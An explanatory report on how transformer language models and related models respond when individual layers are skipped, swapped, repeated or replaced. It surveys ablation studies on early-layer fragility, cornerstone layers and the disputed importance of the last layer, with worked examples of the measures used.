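# Which layers a deep transformer can lose: fragile early layers, the last-layer exception and the number of possible outputs

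## What is a layer, and what does it mean to skip, repeat or swap one?

A transformer is a neural network that turns a sequence of inputs into predictions by passing it through a stack of layers. The layers share one design, but each has its own parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Nearly all large language models are transformers, and so are many models that classify images or fill in missing entries in tables. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers, and Meta's smaller Llama 2 7B has 32.

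To find out what a layer contributes, researchers take a trained model and skip the layer, run it twice or swap it with its neighbour, usually without retraining the model. They then measure how much worse the predictions become. Losing one of the first layers usually does the most damage and losing most of the middle and later ones the least, but in some models the last layer is critical too. Skipping layers that a model can do without makes it faster. The results are also evidence about whether each layer has its own function or many layers repeatedly refine the same prediction.

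### From input to prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next one. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) defines a transformer as an embedding, a stack of layers and an unembedding. The embedding turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, by adding a vector for the token to a vector for its position in the text. Each layer then adds its output to the vector at each position, which keeps the same number of entries throughout. At any depth, this vector is therefore the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls it the residual stream.

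If x(l) is the stream that enters layer l, and f_l is the function that the layer computes, the update is

x(l+1) = x(l) + f_l(x(l)).

The function f_l has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. The layer multiplies each position's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one position's query with another's key, divided by a constant, gives a score. A softmax (exponentiate, then divide by the total) turns a position's scores into weights that sum to 1, and the position receives the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. In models that produce text from left to right, a mask gives later positions a weight of zero. The second part, the feed-forward network, handles each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function such as setting negative numbers to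 zero, and multiplies by another matrix. Most models run attention first and apply the feed-forward network to the result, though the Pythia language models run the two in parallel. In this report, "layer" and "block" both mean attention and the feed-forward network together.

The last layer is followed by the unembedding, or decoder, a matrix with one row for each possible output. Multiplying this matrix by the stream gives each output a score, called a logit, and a final softmax converts the logits into probabilities. A yes-or-no classifier can use a single row, but a language model needs one for each token in its vocabulary. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the vocabulary size as about 50,000 tokens for GPT-2 and Pythia and more than 250,000 for BLOOM.

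Transformers also contain normalisation steps. Layer normalisation subtracts a vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation and applies a learned scale and shift. The original transformer of 2017 normalised after each update, which makes the new stream Norm(x + f(x)). This is called post-norm. Most current models use pre-norm, which normalises before each update, giving x + f(Norm(x)), and once more before the decoder. They use it because it trains more reliably. In *Peri-LN*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 1.5 billion parameters, and the average final loss was 5.38 with post-norm and 3.29 with pre-norm. Researchers disagree about why post-norm trains less reliably. Yang and colleagues attribute it to exploding gradients (the correction signals that training sends back through the layers), while Kim and colleagues attribute it to vanishing gradients. Chen and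 Wei (2026) agree with Kim and colleagues in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* and propose a repair.

The effect of skipping a layer depends on where the model applies normalisation. In a pre-norm model, normalisation is part of f_l and not on the main path, so removing f_l leaves x(l) unchanged. In a post-norm model, the stream itself passes through the normalisation, so an experimenter who removes f_l must also decide whether to remove the normalisation. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) reports that the size of the stream grows with depth in an untrained pre-norm model but stays constant in an untrained post-norm one.

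The definitions below fit the plain sum used in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama, but some recent models depart from it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on a large open model, describes several parallel streams that the network mixes at every layer, and this mixing would continue even if the layer's output were zero. *Depth Memory* (2026) describes Attention Residuals, a design from the Kimi team in which each layer's input is a learned weighted average of all earlier outputs, so deleting one output would also shift the weights on the others.

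### Why a layer can go missing at all

Skipping a layer depends on the residual connection, which adds the layer's output to its input. In a network without residual connections, three layers compute f_3(f_2(f_1(x))). The third layer's only input is the second layer's output, so if the second is removed, the third receives numbers in a form it wasn't trained on. In a residual network, the third layer's input is the sum of the embedding, f_1's output and f_2's output. Removing f_2 leaves the embedding plus f_1's output, in a vector with the same number of entries.

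Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, compare a transformer's layers to painters on an assembly line. Each painter receives the canvas, adds a few strokes or none, and passes it on. If one painter is absent, the next still gets a usable canvas. The researchers offer the comparison as a tool for thinking, not a rigorous theory.

The residual connection makes a skip possible without making it harmless. Written out for two layers, the stream is

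x(3) = x(1) + f_1(x(1)) + f_2(x(1) + f_1(x(1))).

Without the first layer, the output becomes x(1) + f_2(x(1)). The f_1 term is gone, and the output of f_2 changes because its input is different. In a deep stack, this second effect runs through every later layer. It can add to the damage, or reduce it if later layers happen to compensate for the missing part. The drop in performance after a skip is the net result of both effects, so a small drop does not prove that the layer did nothing.

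### The changes, written out

Take a stack of four layers, numbered from 1. (Most of the experimental papers count from 0, so that their layer 0 is the first.)

| Change | Order | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1-2-3-4 | Every layer runs in its place |
| Skipping layer 2 (zero ablation) | 1-3-4 | Layer 2 adds nothing |
| Mean ablation of layer 2 | 1-m-3-4 | Layer 2 adds the same average vector, m, whatever the input |
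| Swapping layers 2 and 3 | 1-3-2-4 | Both run, in exchanged positions |
| Replacing layer 3 with a copy of layer 2 | 1-2-2-4 | Layer 2 runs twice and layer 3's computation disappears |
| Repeating layer 2 | 1-2-2-3-4 | Layer 2 runs twice and layer 3 still runs |

Researchers use mean ablation because zero is a somewhat arbitrary substitute for a layer's output. If a layer adds nearly the same large vector to every input, later layers will have adapted to that constant, and setting it to zero disturbs them even if the layer carried no information about the particular input. Belrose and colleagues raise this problem, and when they erased single directions from the stream, they replaced them with average values. For whole layers, they used a plain skip. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) did the same in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* because they wanted their deletions to match their swaps.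 For example, the deletion 1-2-4-5 matches the swap 1-2-4-3-5.

Replacement and repetition are easy to confuse. Sun and colleagues, for example, use the name "Middle Repeat" for an experiment that replaces the centre layer's neighbours with copies of the centre layer. The table classes this as replacement because the neighbours' own computations are lost. They also tried changes to whole runs of layers. With six layers, skipping the middle run gives 1-6 and reversing it gives 1-5-4-3-2-6. In their parallel variant, layers 2 to 5 all receive the output of layer 1, and layer 6 receives the average of their outputs.

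Skipping, repeating and swapping layers test different things. In *Is One Layer Enough?*, Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026) studied tabular foundation models, which are transformers that predict missing labels in a table from labelled rows in the input. They use skipping to measure how much a layer contributes. Repeating a layer tests whether it has learned a refinement that works more than once, in which case a second pass should help. Swapping tests whether the order of layers matters. As they point out, a swap also disturbs two layers at once, so a bad result can mean that order is important or only that more of the model was disturbed.

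### Measuring the damage

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares the altered model's output probabilities q with the original model's probabilities p. It is the sum, over all possible outputs, of p × ln(p/q), and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Suppose that after "The cat sat on the" a model gives "mat", "sofa" and "roof" probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and that with one layer missing it gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The divergence is

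0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.2355 − 0.0811 − 0.0693 ≈ 0.085.

Top-1 agreement, a cruder measure, is the share of cases in which the altered and original models rank the same output first. In the example they agree on "mat". They would still agree if the alteration had flattened the probabilities to 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, though the divergence would be about 0.29. They would disagree if the probabilities were 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, even though the divergence would be only 0.21. The two measures can therefore rank the same alterations differently.

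Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the actual text, and lower is better. The loss on each token is −ln of the probability the model gave it, and perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4.

For classifiers with two classes, Balef and colleagues report ROC-AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), averaged over 49 small and medium-sized datasets. ROC-AUC is the chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Because it depends only on how the model ranks cases, ROC-AUC would not change if removing a layer shrank every predicted probability to a tenth of its value, even though the probabilities would be badly wrong.

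### The first deletions

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) applied the deletion test to two image classifiers in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, a year before the transformer was introduced. One was a 110-layer residual network, grouped into 54 blocks that each add their output to a running signal, as a transformer layer does. The other was a 15-layer network of the older VGG type, whose layers don't add to a running signal. Veit and colleagues gave all the VGG layers the same width so that they could remove any one of them. They trained both networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, and then deleted one block or layer at a time.

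Deleting any single layer of the VGG network reduced its accuracy to chance. Deleting a block from the residual network hardly changed its accuracy, and only the blocks that reduce the resolution of the image had a noticeable, though modest, effect. Results were similar for a deeper residual network on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, but deleting the resolution-reducing blocks did more damage there.

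Veit and colleagues explain the contrast by counting paths. The signal can go through or around each block, so a network of n blocks has 2^n paths. Deleting a block removes half of these paths, whereas deleting a layer from the VGG network removes its only path. Most paths pass through about half of the 54 blocks, but nearly all of the training signal came through short paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45 percent of the total. When the researchers retrained the network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active at each step, its error was 5.96 percent, compared with 6.10 percent for normal training.

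The path count is a limited explanation. The blocks are nonlinear, so the output is not a sum of separate contributions from each path. Every block also lies on exactly half of the paths, so the count cannot explain why removing one block would do more damage than removing another. The robustness was limited too. Removing 10 of the 54 blocks raised the error to around 20 percent, roughly three times the normal rate, and removing 20 made performance collapse. Shuffling the blocks also raised the error, which grew gradually as the new order differed more from the old.

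Belrose and colleagues repeated the single-layer deletion on Pythia 6.9B, a language model with 32 layers. Only the first layer proved crucial, and deleting any other layer barely raised the perplexity. They add that the first layer had already stood out in the 2016 experiment. Veit and colleagues attributed the peaks in their results to the blocks that reduce resolution, and did not single out the first layer.

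Later work has confirmed only part of this picture. Lad and colleagues found that removing or moving the first layer was catastrophic in every language model they tried, while doing the same to middle layers did little damage. Swapping the last two layers ruined some models' predictions but left GPT-2's largely intact, and Balef and colleagues judge the last layer less important in tabular models than in language models. We therefore need to explain why the early layers are fragile, why most of the middle layers are dispensable, and why the last layer is critical in only some models.

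## Which layers does a language model suffer most from losing?

In nearly every language model that researchers have tested by removing layers one at a time, one of the earliest layers is among the most damaging to lose. Results for the other layers vary more. In some experiments a layer in the middle of the stack was critical, in one the last layer was about as important as the first, and in another only the first mattered.

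### The first layer

Belrose and colleagues found that only the first layer of Pythia 6.9B was crucial. They measured the damage from removing a layer on held-out text from the Pile, the dataset used to train Pythia. They knew of no earlier test of this kind on a transformer.

Lad and colleagues also looked at how the output goes wrong. They skipped every layer in turn in eight models and ran each altered model on one million tokens from the Pile. Four were GPT-2 models, with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and four were Pythia models, with 410 million to 6.9 billion. (The 2025 revision of the study lists sixteen models, including some from the Phi, Qwen and Llama families, but the layer-by-layer deletions cover these eight.)

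Lad and colleagues found that a language model without its first layer spreads its probability thinly over many tokens, rather than confidently repeating one token whatever the input. They measured this with entropy, the sum of −p × ln(p) over all possible tokens. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and about 10.8 when 50,000 tokens share it equally. It was very high after they skipped the first layer.

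Damaging the first layer without removing it causes a different kind of failure. In *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers*, Basu, Basu and Deb (2026) heavily compressed the weights of one layer at a time in GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers and had a perplexity of 23 before compression. Compressing layer 0 raised the perplexity to about 1.5 million, while compressing any layer from 6 to 10 left it between 26 and 29. A model that gave every token in GPT-2's vocabulary the same probability would have a perplexity of about 50,000, so the model with layer 0 compressed gave the correct tokens far less than an equal share. The failure may differ from that of removal because a badly compressed layer adds errors to the residual stream, while a skipped layer adds nothing. Most of the harm came from the first matrix in layer 0's feed-forward network, one of 468 matrices in the model. Compressing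 that matrix alone raised the perplexity to about 460,000. Basu and colleagues warn that their simple compression method inflates the absolute numbers.

The first layer also stands out in hybrid models, which combine full attention with linear attention or state-space layers. Full attention compares each token with every earlier one. Linear attention and state-space layers need less computation because they carry forward a running summary of fixed size instead. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) studied two small hybrids in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*. Qwen3.5-0.8B has 24 layers, 18 with linear attention and 6 with full attention. Falcon-H1-0.5B has 36 blocks, each with a state-space path and an attention path side by side.

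One experiment removed six randomly chosen layers from the Qwen model in each of five trials. The intact model had a perplexity of 7.6. Perplexity rose to 204,370 in the one trial that removed layer 0 and averaged 350 in the other four. A single trial is weak evidence, and five other layers were missing too, but its perplexity was almost 600 times the average of the other trials.

### The cheap majority

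Most other deletions do far less harm. Lad and colleagues report that models with a layer skipped or two neighbouring layers swapped kept 72 to 95 percent of their original top-1 predictions without retraining. They don't say which layers gave the highest and lowest figures. The range presumably describes the large middle part of the stack and excludes the first layer, whose loss they call catastrophic. At 72 percent, the model's first choice still changed for more than one token in four.

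Models with more layers were more robust, and GPT-2 models were more robust than Pythia models. Lad and colleagues suspect two causes for GPT-2's advantage. GPT-2's developers trained it with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training and probably encourages redundancy. GPT-2 layers are also smaller. The largest GPT-2 and Pythia 1.4B have nearly the same number of parameters, but GPT-2 divides them among 48 layers and Pythia among 24, so skipping one GPT-2 layer removes about half as many parameters. The experiments can't separate the two causes.

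Basu and colleagues found that removing any one of 21 of Llama 2 7B's 32 layers raises perplexity by less than half a point. An increase of that size is small but not negligible, since half a point is about 8 percent of the 6.31 they measured for the intact Mistral 7B, a model of similar size. Removing any one of the other 11 layers raises perplexity by more. This suggests that the layers vary gradually in importance, rather than one being indispensable and the other 31 interchangeable.

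### Cornerstone layers

If two layers do the same job, removing either one does little harm, so a test that skips one layer at a time would class both as unimportant. *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi, 2024) therefore uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Here the members are parts of the network, and the winnings are the model's accuracy on a test.

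Suppose a model with two layers, A and B, scores 80 percent. It scores 60 with A alone, 30 with B alone and 25 with neither. Adding A to the empty model gains 35 points, and adding A when B is already there gains 50, so A's Shapley value is the average, 42.5. The corresponding gains for B are 5 and 20, so its value is 12.5. The two values add up to 55, the difference between the full model's score and the empty one's. The drops from single deletions don't add up to this difference, because removing A lowers the score by 50 points and removing B lowers it by 20, for a total of 70.

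With n parts, the value of part i is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ].

The sum runs over every set S of parts that excludes i, and v(S) is the model's accuracy when only the parts in S are running. The fraction is the share of all orders in which the parts can be added where exactly the members of S come before i.

Zhang and colleagues treated the attention and the feed-forward network of each layer as separate players. A model with 32 layers has 64 players and 2^64 possible combinations, far too many to test, so they removed at most four parts at a time, and only adjacent ones, which required about 250 tests. They argue that the omitted combinations contribute almost nothing, since a model that has lost many parts guesses at random whether or not it loses one more. But because every test uses a nearly complete model, the resulting values are less independent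 of ordinary deletion than the formula implies. Two distant layers that can compensate for each other's loss could still both look unimportant, because the tests never remove them together.

The researchers tested Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B on six sets of questions with two or more answer choices, covering reading comprehension, science and common sense. Mixtral is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers has eight feed-forward networks, called experts, and runs only some of them for each token. In all three models, a few early parts received a disproportionate share of the credit, and the researchers call these *cornerstone layers*. In Llama 3 8B they are the attention and feed-forward network of layer 0 and the feed-forward network of layer 1. In Llama 3 70B the third cornerstone is the feed-forward network of layer 3. In Mixtral the third is the experts of layer 1 according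 to the paper's table, but those of layer 3 according to its text.

The top three parts hold 29.1 percent of the total credit in Llama 3 8B, 37.0 percent in Llama 3 70B and 37.5 percent in Mixtral. If credit were divided equally, three parts would hold 4.7 percent in a model with 64 parts and 1.9 percent in Llama 3 70B, which has 160.

Zhang and colleagues then removed one part at a time. Losing a cornerstone reduced accuracy by an average of 29.3 percent in Llama 3 8B, 36.7 percent in Llama 3 70B and 23.5 percent in Mixtral. Losing any other part reduced it by an average of 1.6, 0.9 and 1.3 percent, respectively. The damage from losing a cornerstone is worse than these figures suggest, because random guessing still gets a quarter to a half of such questions right. In the Llama models, accuracy was often no better than guessing after one cornerstone was removed. Mixtral stayed above that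 level on five of the six tests, and the researchers speculate that switching among experts keeps a model from relying too heavily on one part.

Losing half of the first layer is enough to ruin a Llama model. The next few layers are also fragile, though less so.

### Critical layers in the middle

In all of Zhang's tests, the model chooses among a few given answers. On longer tasks, the layers that matter most are different. In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) set all the weights of one layer at a time to zero in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They scored the models on GSM8K and MATH500, two collections of mathematical problems for which a model writes out a solution.

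Removing layer 23 of 28 reduced Qwen's accuracy the most. In Llama, which has 32 layers, removing layer 15 or 18 caused the largest falls. Removing any of these layers reduced accuracy by 60 to 80 percent from its normal level. Qwen still wrote fluent text without layer 23, so its lower accuracy was not due to a general breakdown. But removing layer 1 from Qwen, or either of the first two layers from Llama, left the model unable to produce coherent text.

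Nepal and colleagues repeated the experiment on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, and found no critical layer. The largest drops were only 10 to 30 percent. They also tested four versions of each model: the original, one tuned to follow instructions, one trained on the outputs of a stronger model, and one trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The same layers were critical in nearly all versions, which suggests that the first, general phase of training determines their role.

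This resolves an apparent conflict with Zhang and colleagues, who found no cornerstone in the middle of Llama 3 8B, a close relative of the Llama model that Nepal and colleagues used. Zhang and colleagues removed half-layers and Nepal and colleagues removed whole ones, but the factual test shows that the task alone can account for the different results. It is unclear why the task matters. The critical layers may do work that mathematics depends on, as Nepal and colleagues propose. Errors can also accumulate over a written solution, where one wrong step can spoil the answer, so moderate damage at each token could greatly reduce final accuracy. But accumulation alone would not explain why removing layer 23 does so much more harm than removing most of its neighbours.

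A middle layer was also the most damaging to remove in one of the hybrids. Borobia and colleagues removed one component at a time and averaged the loss of accuracy on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and ARC-Challenge. In the Qwen hybrid, removing layer 15 lowered accuracy most, followed by layer 0. Layer 15 is one of only six layers with full attention, and two of the others, layers 7 and 3, were also among the more sensitive. A layer with few others of its kind may be harder for the rest of the network to compensate for. In Falcon, removing the state-space path of the first block did the most damage, and the damage from removing attention was spread more evenly. Late components mattered little in either model. The sizes of the drops can't be compared between the two models, because skipping a Qwen layer also removes its feed-forward network, while cutting one path in Falcon leaves the other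 path and the feed-forward network running.

Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, removed every possible run of consecutive layers from another recent Qwen model, the 36-layer Qwen3-8B. They scored each shortened model on six subjects from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Accuracy collapsed when the missing run extended across layer 6, but skipping layers beyond 25 was roughly neutral. Because longer runs remove more of the model, the experiment locates a sensitive region but doesn't show that layer 6 is indispensable by itself.

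### Disagreement about the last layer

Lad and colleagues write that removing the final layer breaks the model much as removing the first does. The abstract of the conference version of *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* also places the worst damage in the early and final layers. But Belrose and colleagues found that skipping any layer after the first did almost no damage. Both groups tested Pythia 6.9B on text from the same collection, so differences in architecture or training can't explain the conflict.

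Lad and colleagues used KL divergence and top-1 agreement, while Belrose and colleagues used perplexity. A model's probabilities can shift a good deal while its average score on real text changes less, but a broken model should do badly on both. Presentation may explain part of the gap. Belrose and colleagues show the losses in a graph without giving a number for the last layer, and a moderate loss elsewhere could look flat on an axis long enough to fit the first layer's damage. Lad and colleagues are most specific about swaps of the last two layers, which were catastrophic in Pythia but not in GPT-2. Exact losses for the last layer of Pythia 6.9B, on both kinds of measure, would resolve the disagreement.

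The other studies lean towards a dispensable last layer, with the partial exception of Nepal and colleagues, who mention some weakness in the final layers of the Llama models, though not in Qwen. But these studies mostly used question answering to measure the effect of single deletions. A last layer that mainly adjusts the probabilities of the full vocabulary could be important for predicting text and still make little difference to those answers. Borobia and colleagues found a hint of such a split in Falcon. They compared predictions with and without each component using the logit lens, which reads a prediction from an intermediate layer with the model's final decoder. The KL divergence was far higher for some late state-space paths, at 32.0 in layer 30 and 11.1 in layer 33, although removing late components reduced accuracy only slightly. Neither of those layers is the last of the 36.

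### The results side by side

| Study | Model and number of layers | Measure | Costliest to lose | Is the last layer critical? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belrose and colleagues | Pythia 6.9B, 32 | Perplexity | Layer 0 | No |
| Lad and colleagues | GPT-2, 12 to 48; Pythia, 24 to 32 | KL divergence, top-1 agreement | First and last layers | Yes, though GPT-2 tolerates a swap |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, 32; Llama 3 70B, 80; Mixtral 8x7B, 32 | Accuracy, six question sets | Parts of layer 0 and of layer 1 or 3 | No |
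| Nepal and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, 28 | Accuracy, mathematics | Layer 1 for coherent text, layer 23 for mathematics | No |
| Nepal and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, 32 | Accuracy, mathematics | First two layers for coherent text, layers 15 and 18 for mathematics | Some weakness in the final layers |
| Borobia and colleagues | Qwen3.5-0.8B (hybrid), 24 | Accuracy, two exams | Layer 15, then layer 0 | No |
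| Borobia and colleagues | Falcon-H1-0.5B (hybrid), 36 | Accuracy, two exams | State-space path of the first block | No |
| Westerhoff and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, 36 | Accuracy, MMLU-Pro | Runs of layers that cross layer 6 | No |

Early layers may matter less in some other kinds of model. LLaDA-8B is a diffusion language model, which fills in hidden tokens over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. In *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026), an algorithm chose which of LLaDA's layers to skip, and they were mostly in the first 40 to 60 percent of the stack. The algorithm removed several layers together, and it may still have kept the very first one. In the protein-sequence models covered by *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026), skipping early-to-middle layers generally disturbed later computation the most, but in one model,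 ESM3, skipping the earliest layers had the weakest effects.

A larger gap in the evidence concerns model size. Llama 3 70B is the biggest model in the table, and most of the others have 8 billion parameters or fewer. From the smaller Llama 3 model to the larger, the average drop in performance from losing an ordinary part fell from 1.6 to 0.9 percent, as expected when each part is a smaller fraction of the whole. But the drop from losing a cornerstone rose from 29.3 to 36.7 percent. Some of that rise is probably arithmetic, since a stronger model starts further above chance and so has more performance to lose. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but there is no sign here that the early layers become dispensable as models grow.

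Outside researchers can't extend the comparison to the largest closed models. Skipping a layer means changing the computation inside the network, and the companies that run these models provide their outputs but not their parameters. For large open models such as DeepSeek-V4, the main obstacle is the cost of the hardware.

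## What happens when layers are swapped, replaced or repeated?

Most middle layers can be skipped with little harm to the model's performance. A skipped layer may do very little, or another layer may do much the same work. Swapping layers, or replacing one with a copy of another, helps to distinguish these cases. Suppose that one layer writes the speaker's identity into the residual stream, the next writes the tense of the verb, and neither uses the other's result. The two layers can be swapped without harm, but a copy of one can't supply the information that the other writes. Repeating a layer tests whether it refines its own output.

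### Why a swap should be gentler than a skip

A short calculation predicts how much damage each change should do. Let f and g be the functions of two neighbouring layers, and let x be the stream that enters the first of them. In the normal order, the stream becomes

x + f(x) + g(x + f(x)).

If f(x) is small compared with x, the second layer's output is approximately g(x) + J_g f(x). Here J_g is the Jacobian of g, a matrix of the rates at which each entry of g's output changes with each entry of its input. With f and g as shorthand for f(x) and g(x), the approximate results are:

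| Layers run | Stream afterwards | Normal result minus this one |
|---|---|---|
| f, then g (normal) | x + f + g + J_g f | 0 |
| g, then f (swap) | x + f + g + J_f g | J_g f − J_f g |
| g only (f skipped) | x + g | f + J_g f |
| g, then g (f replaced) | x + 2g + J_g g | (f − g) + J_g(f − g) |

Skipping the first layer removes f. A swap keeps both f and g, and changes only the adjustment that each layer makes in response to the other. If the layers hardly respond to each other, or if the two adjustments are alike and cancel, the swap does almost no harm. Replacement is harmless only when f and g are nearly the same vector.

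For example, suppose the stream is a single number, x = 10, and the two layers add f(x) = 0.1x + 2 and then g(x) = 0.2x. The normal order gives 15.6, swapping the layers gives 15.2 and skipping f gives 12, so the errors are 0.4 and 3.6. Replacing f with a copy of g gives 14.4, an error of 1.2. Replacement looks mild here because f and g can't be at right angles when the stream is a single number. They can be in a real stream, which has hundreds or thousands of entries. If they are also equally long, f − g is about 1.4 times as long as f, so replacing the layer should do more damage than skipping it.

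The argument relies on layers responding weakly to small changes, which isn't true of every layer. In *No Free Swap*, Garcia (2026) estimated the most that each layer can magnify a small change in its input in two 24-layer models. In GPT-2 Medium, the average factor was about 18 for the first layer, 1.1 to 1.5 for layers 4 to 11, below 1 for layers 14 to 22, and 2.2 for the last. In Pythia 410M, it was 15 for the first layer, fell to about 1 at layer 12 and rose to 12 at the last. These are worst cases, and the vector that a neighbouring layer actually adds may be magnified much less. Still, the estimates give no reason to expect a swap to have little effect at the start of either model or at the end of Pythia.

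### Swapping neighbours

Lad and colleagues found largely the same pattern when they swapped adjacent layers in GPT-2 and Pythia models. Swapping two neighbouring middle layers did less harm than skipping one. The exceptions were at the ends of the stack. Swapping the first two layers was catastrophic in every model, and swapping the last two was catastrophic in some, though not in GPT-2.

The difference in magnification may explain why GPT-2 tolerates the last swap better. When the last two layers change places, the last layer receives a stream that lacks its neighbour's output, and a layer that magnifies changes twelvefold can produce a much larger error than one that magnifies them twofold. This evidence is only suggestive, because Garcia measured one model from each family.

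Lad and colleagues also compared what layers in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 1.4B added to the stream before and after being swapped. Most components added much the same output in their new position. In the first half of the network, the feed-forward part of a layer that had moved one place earlier also produced output similar to that of the layer it displaced. This suggests that neighbouring layers do some of the same work and that a layer partly adapts to its position. In the second half, the feed-forward parts still produced their usual output, but it had little in common with their neighbours' output, a sign of specialisation. The attention parts became more alike from layer to layer in GPT-2 XL, but more sensitive to their position in Pythia.

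Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025), in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, swapped neighbouring blocks of one, two, four and eight layers in 24-layer models with 1.7 billion parameters. In a model trained in the ordinary way, swapping single layers did little harm except near the input, even when the swap involved the last layer. But accuracy fell quickly as the blocks grew, and swapping eight-layer blocks in the middle reduced it to chance.

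Models grown during training were more robust. They started with a few layers, and the researchers repeatedly inserted copies of four middle layers, which became different from one another with further training. Exchanging blocks of up to four layers caused a fairly small loss, and performance stayed above chance even with blocks of eight. Reversing four consecutive layers did far more damage than exchanging blocks of two or four, especially when the reversed layers crossed a boundary between inserted blocks, so the order within a block mattered more than the order of the blocks. The ordinary model still worked fairly well when its later layers ran in reverse.

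### Rearranging the whole middle of the stack

Sun and colleagues made much larger changes. They left the first and last layers of Llama 2 7B in place and altered a run of layers between them, which ranged in length from one layer to nearly the whole stack. They tested each version on science questions (ARC), common sense (HellaSwag), ambiguous pronouns (WinoGrande), school mathematics (GSM8K) and predicting the last word of a passage (LAMBADA). They rescaled each score so that random guessing was 0 and the intact model was 1, then took the median across tasks. They ran similar tests on BERT-Large, an older 24-layer model that reads a whole text at once instead of predicting the next token.

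The changes rank as follows, from least to most harmful:

| Change to the middle layers | Whose computations remain? |
|---|---|
| In parallel, with the average fed back for three passes in all | All layers |
| Random order, averaged over ten shuffles | All layers |
| Reverse order | All layers |
| In parallel, one pass | All layers |
| Skipped | None |
| Replaced with copies of the centre layer | The centre layer only |

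Every version that kept all the layers did better than skipping them, whatever the order. The layers therefore contribute something useful even when their input comes from the wrong layer, and for most tasks keeping the layers matters more than keeping their order. Order still has an effect, since shuffling the layers did less damage than reversing them. This may be because a random shuffle leaves about half of the pairs of layers in their original order, while a full reversal leaves none.

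Sun and colleagues were surprised that running layers in parallel once did worse than running them in reverse order. Part of the reason may be that averaging shrinks each layer's contribution. When m layers all receive the stream x and the model averages their results, it gets x plus one m-th of the sum of their outputs, and no layer can use another's output. Feeding the average back in adds a further share of each output and lets the layers use one another's outputs from the previous pass. This fits their finding that the best number of passes was roughly proportional to the number of parallel layers. Their own explanation, which could also be true, is that, like a painter of wheels who waits until there is a car, some layers contribute only after others have prepared the stream.

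The results only partly carry over to other models. Mistral 7B behaved much like Llama 2 7B, but Pythia 6.9B was less robust, particularly to reordering its layers. Tabular models also depend on layer order. In *When Does Depth Help?* (2026), shuffling the layers reduced average accuracy over 60 datasets from 0.806 to 0.650.

### Why copies of one layer did worst

Replacing the middle layers with copies of the centre layer was by far the most harmful change, and scores quickly fell to the level of guessing. If the middle layers were interchangeable, the copies should have worked nearly as well as the originals. Sun and colleagues conclude that the middle layers share a representation but perform different operations on it.

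Copies of another layer can't do the missing layers' work, and they do more harm than skipping those layers because they add similar output again and again. Suppose that 16 layers write vectors of length 1, all at right angles to one another. Their sum has a length of 4 (the square root of 16), so skipping them leaves an error of 4. If 16 copies of another layer replace them and all write the same vector of length 1, at right angles to the missing sum, the stream also gains a vector of length 16. The total error is then √(4² + 16²), or about 16.5. Real copies don't write exactly the same vector each time, because the stream changes between passes, but any consistent direction in their outputs will still build up.

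Measurements of the stream in Llama 2 7B agree with this account. When a short run of middle layers was skipped, the similarities between the streams at different depths followed the same trend as in the intact model. When copies of the centre layer replaced those layers, the stream drifted further from its usual state with each pass through the copied layer, and its variance grew sharply in the last two layers. The later layers therefore received input unlike any in their training.

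### Mathematics and the order of layers

Most of the changes, including reversing layers, skipping them and running them in parallel, lowered scores most steeply on ARC and GSM8K. As more layers ran in parallel, performance declined gradually on every task except GSM8K. Sun and colleagues propose that reasoning takes place in steps within a single pass through the network, so that one layer depends on a result from an earlier one. Choosing a plausible ending for a story, as in HellaSwag, may only require the relevant associations to reach the residual stream, in any order.

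In the first-order calculation, the term J_g f is a later layer's response to what an earlier layer wrote. If an addition happens in two steps, that response is the second step, and swapping the layers removes it. Running layers in parallel removes every such response among them.

One example suggests that the failures can come from calculation errors rather than from misunderstanding the question. Llama 2 7B, with some of its middle layers run in parallel, was asked for the total cost of three sets of clothes. It set up the right sums but got every answer wrong. It gave 16.50 × 3 as 50.50 instead of 49.50, and 42 × 3 as 142 instead of 126. Its subtotals add up to 263, but it gave the total as 192.50. The intact model correctly answered 243.

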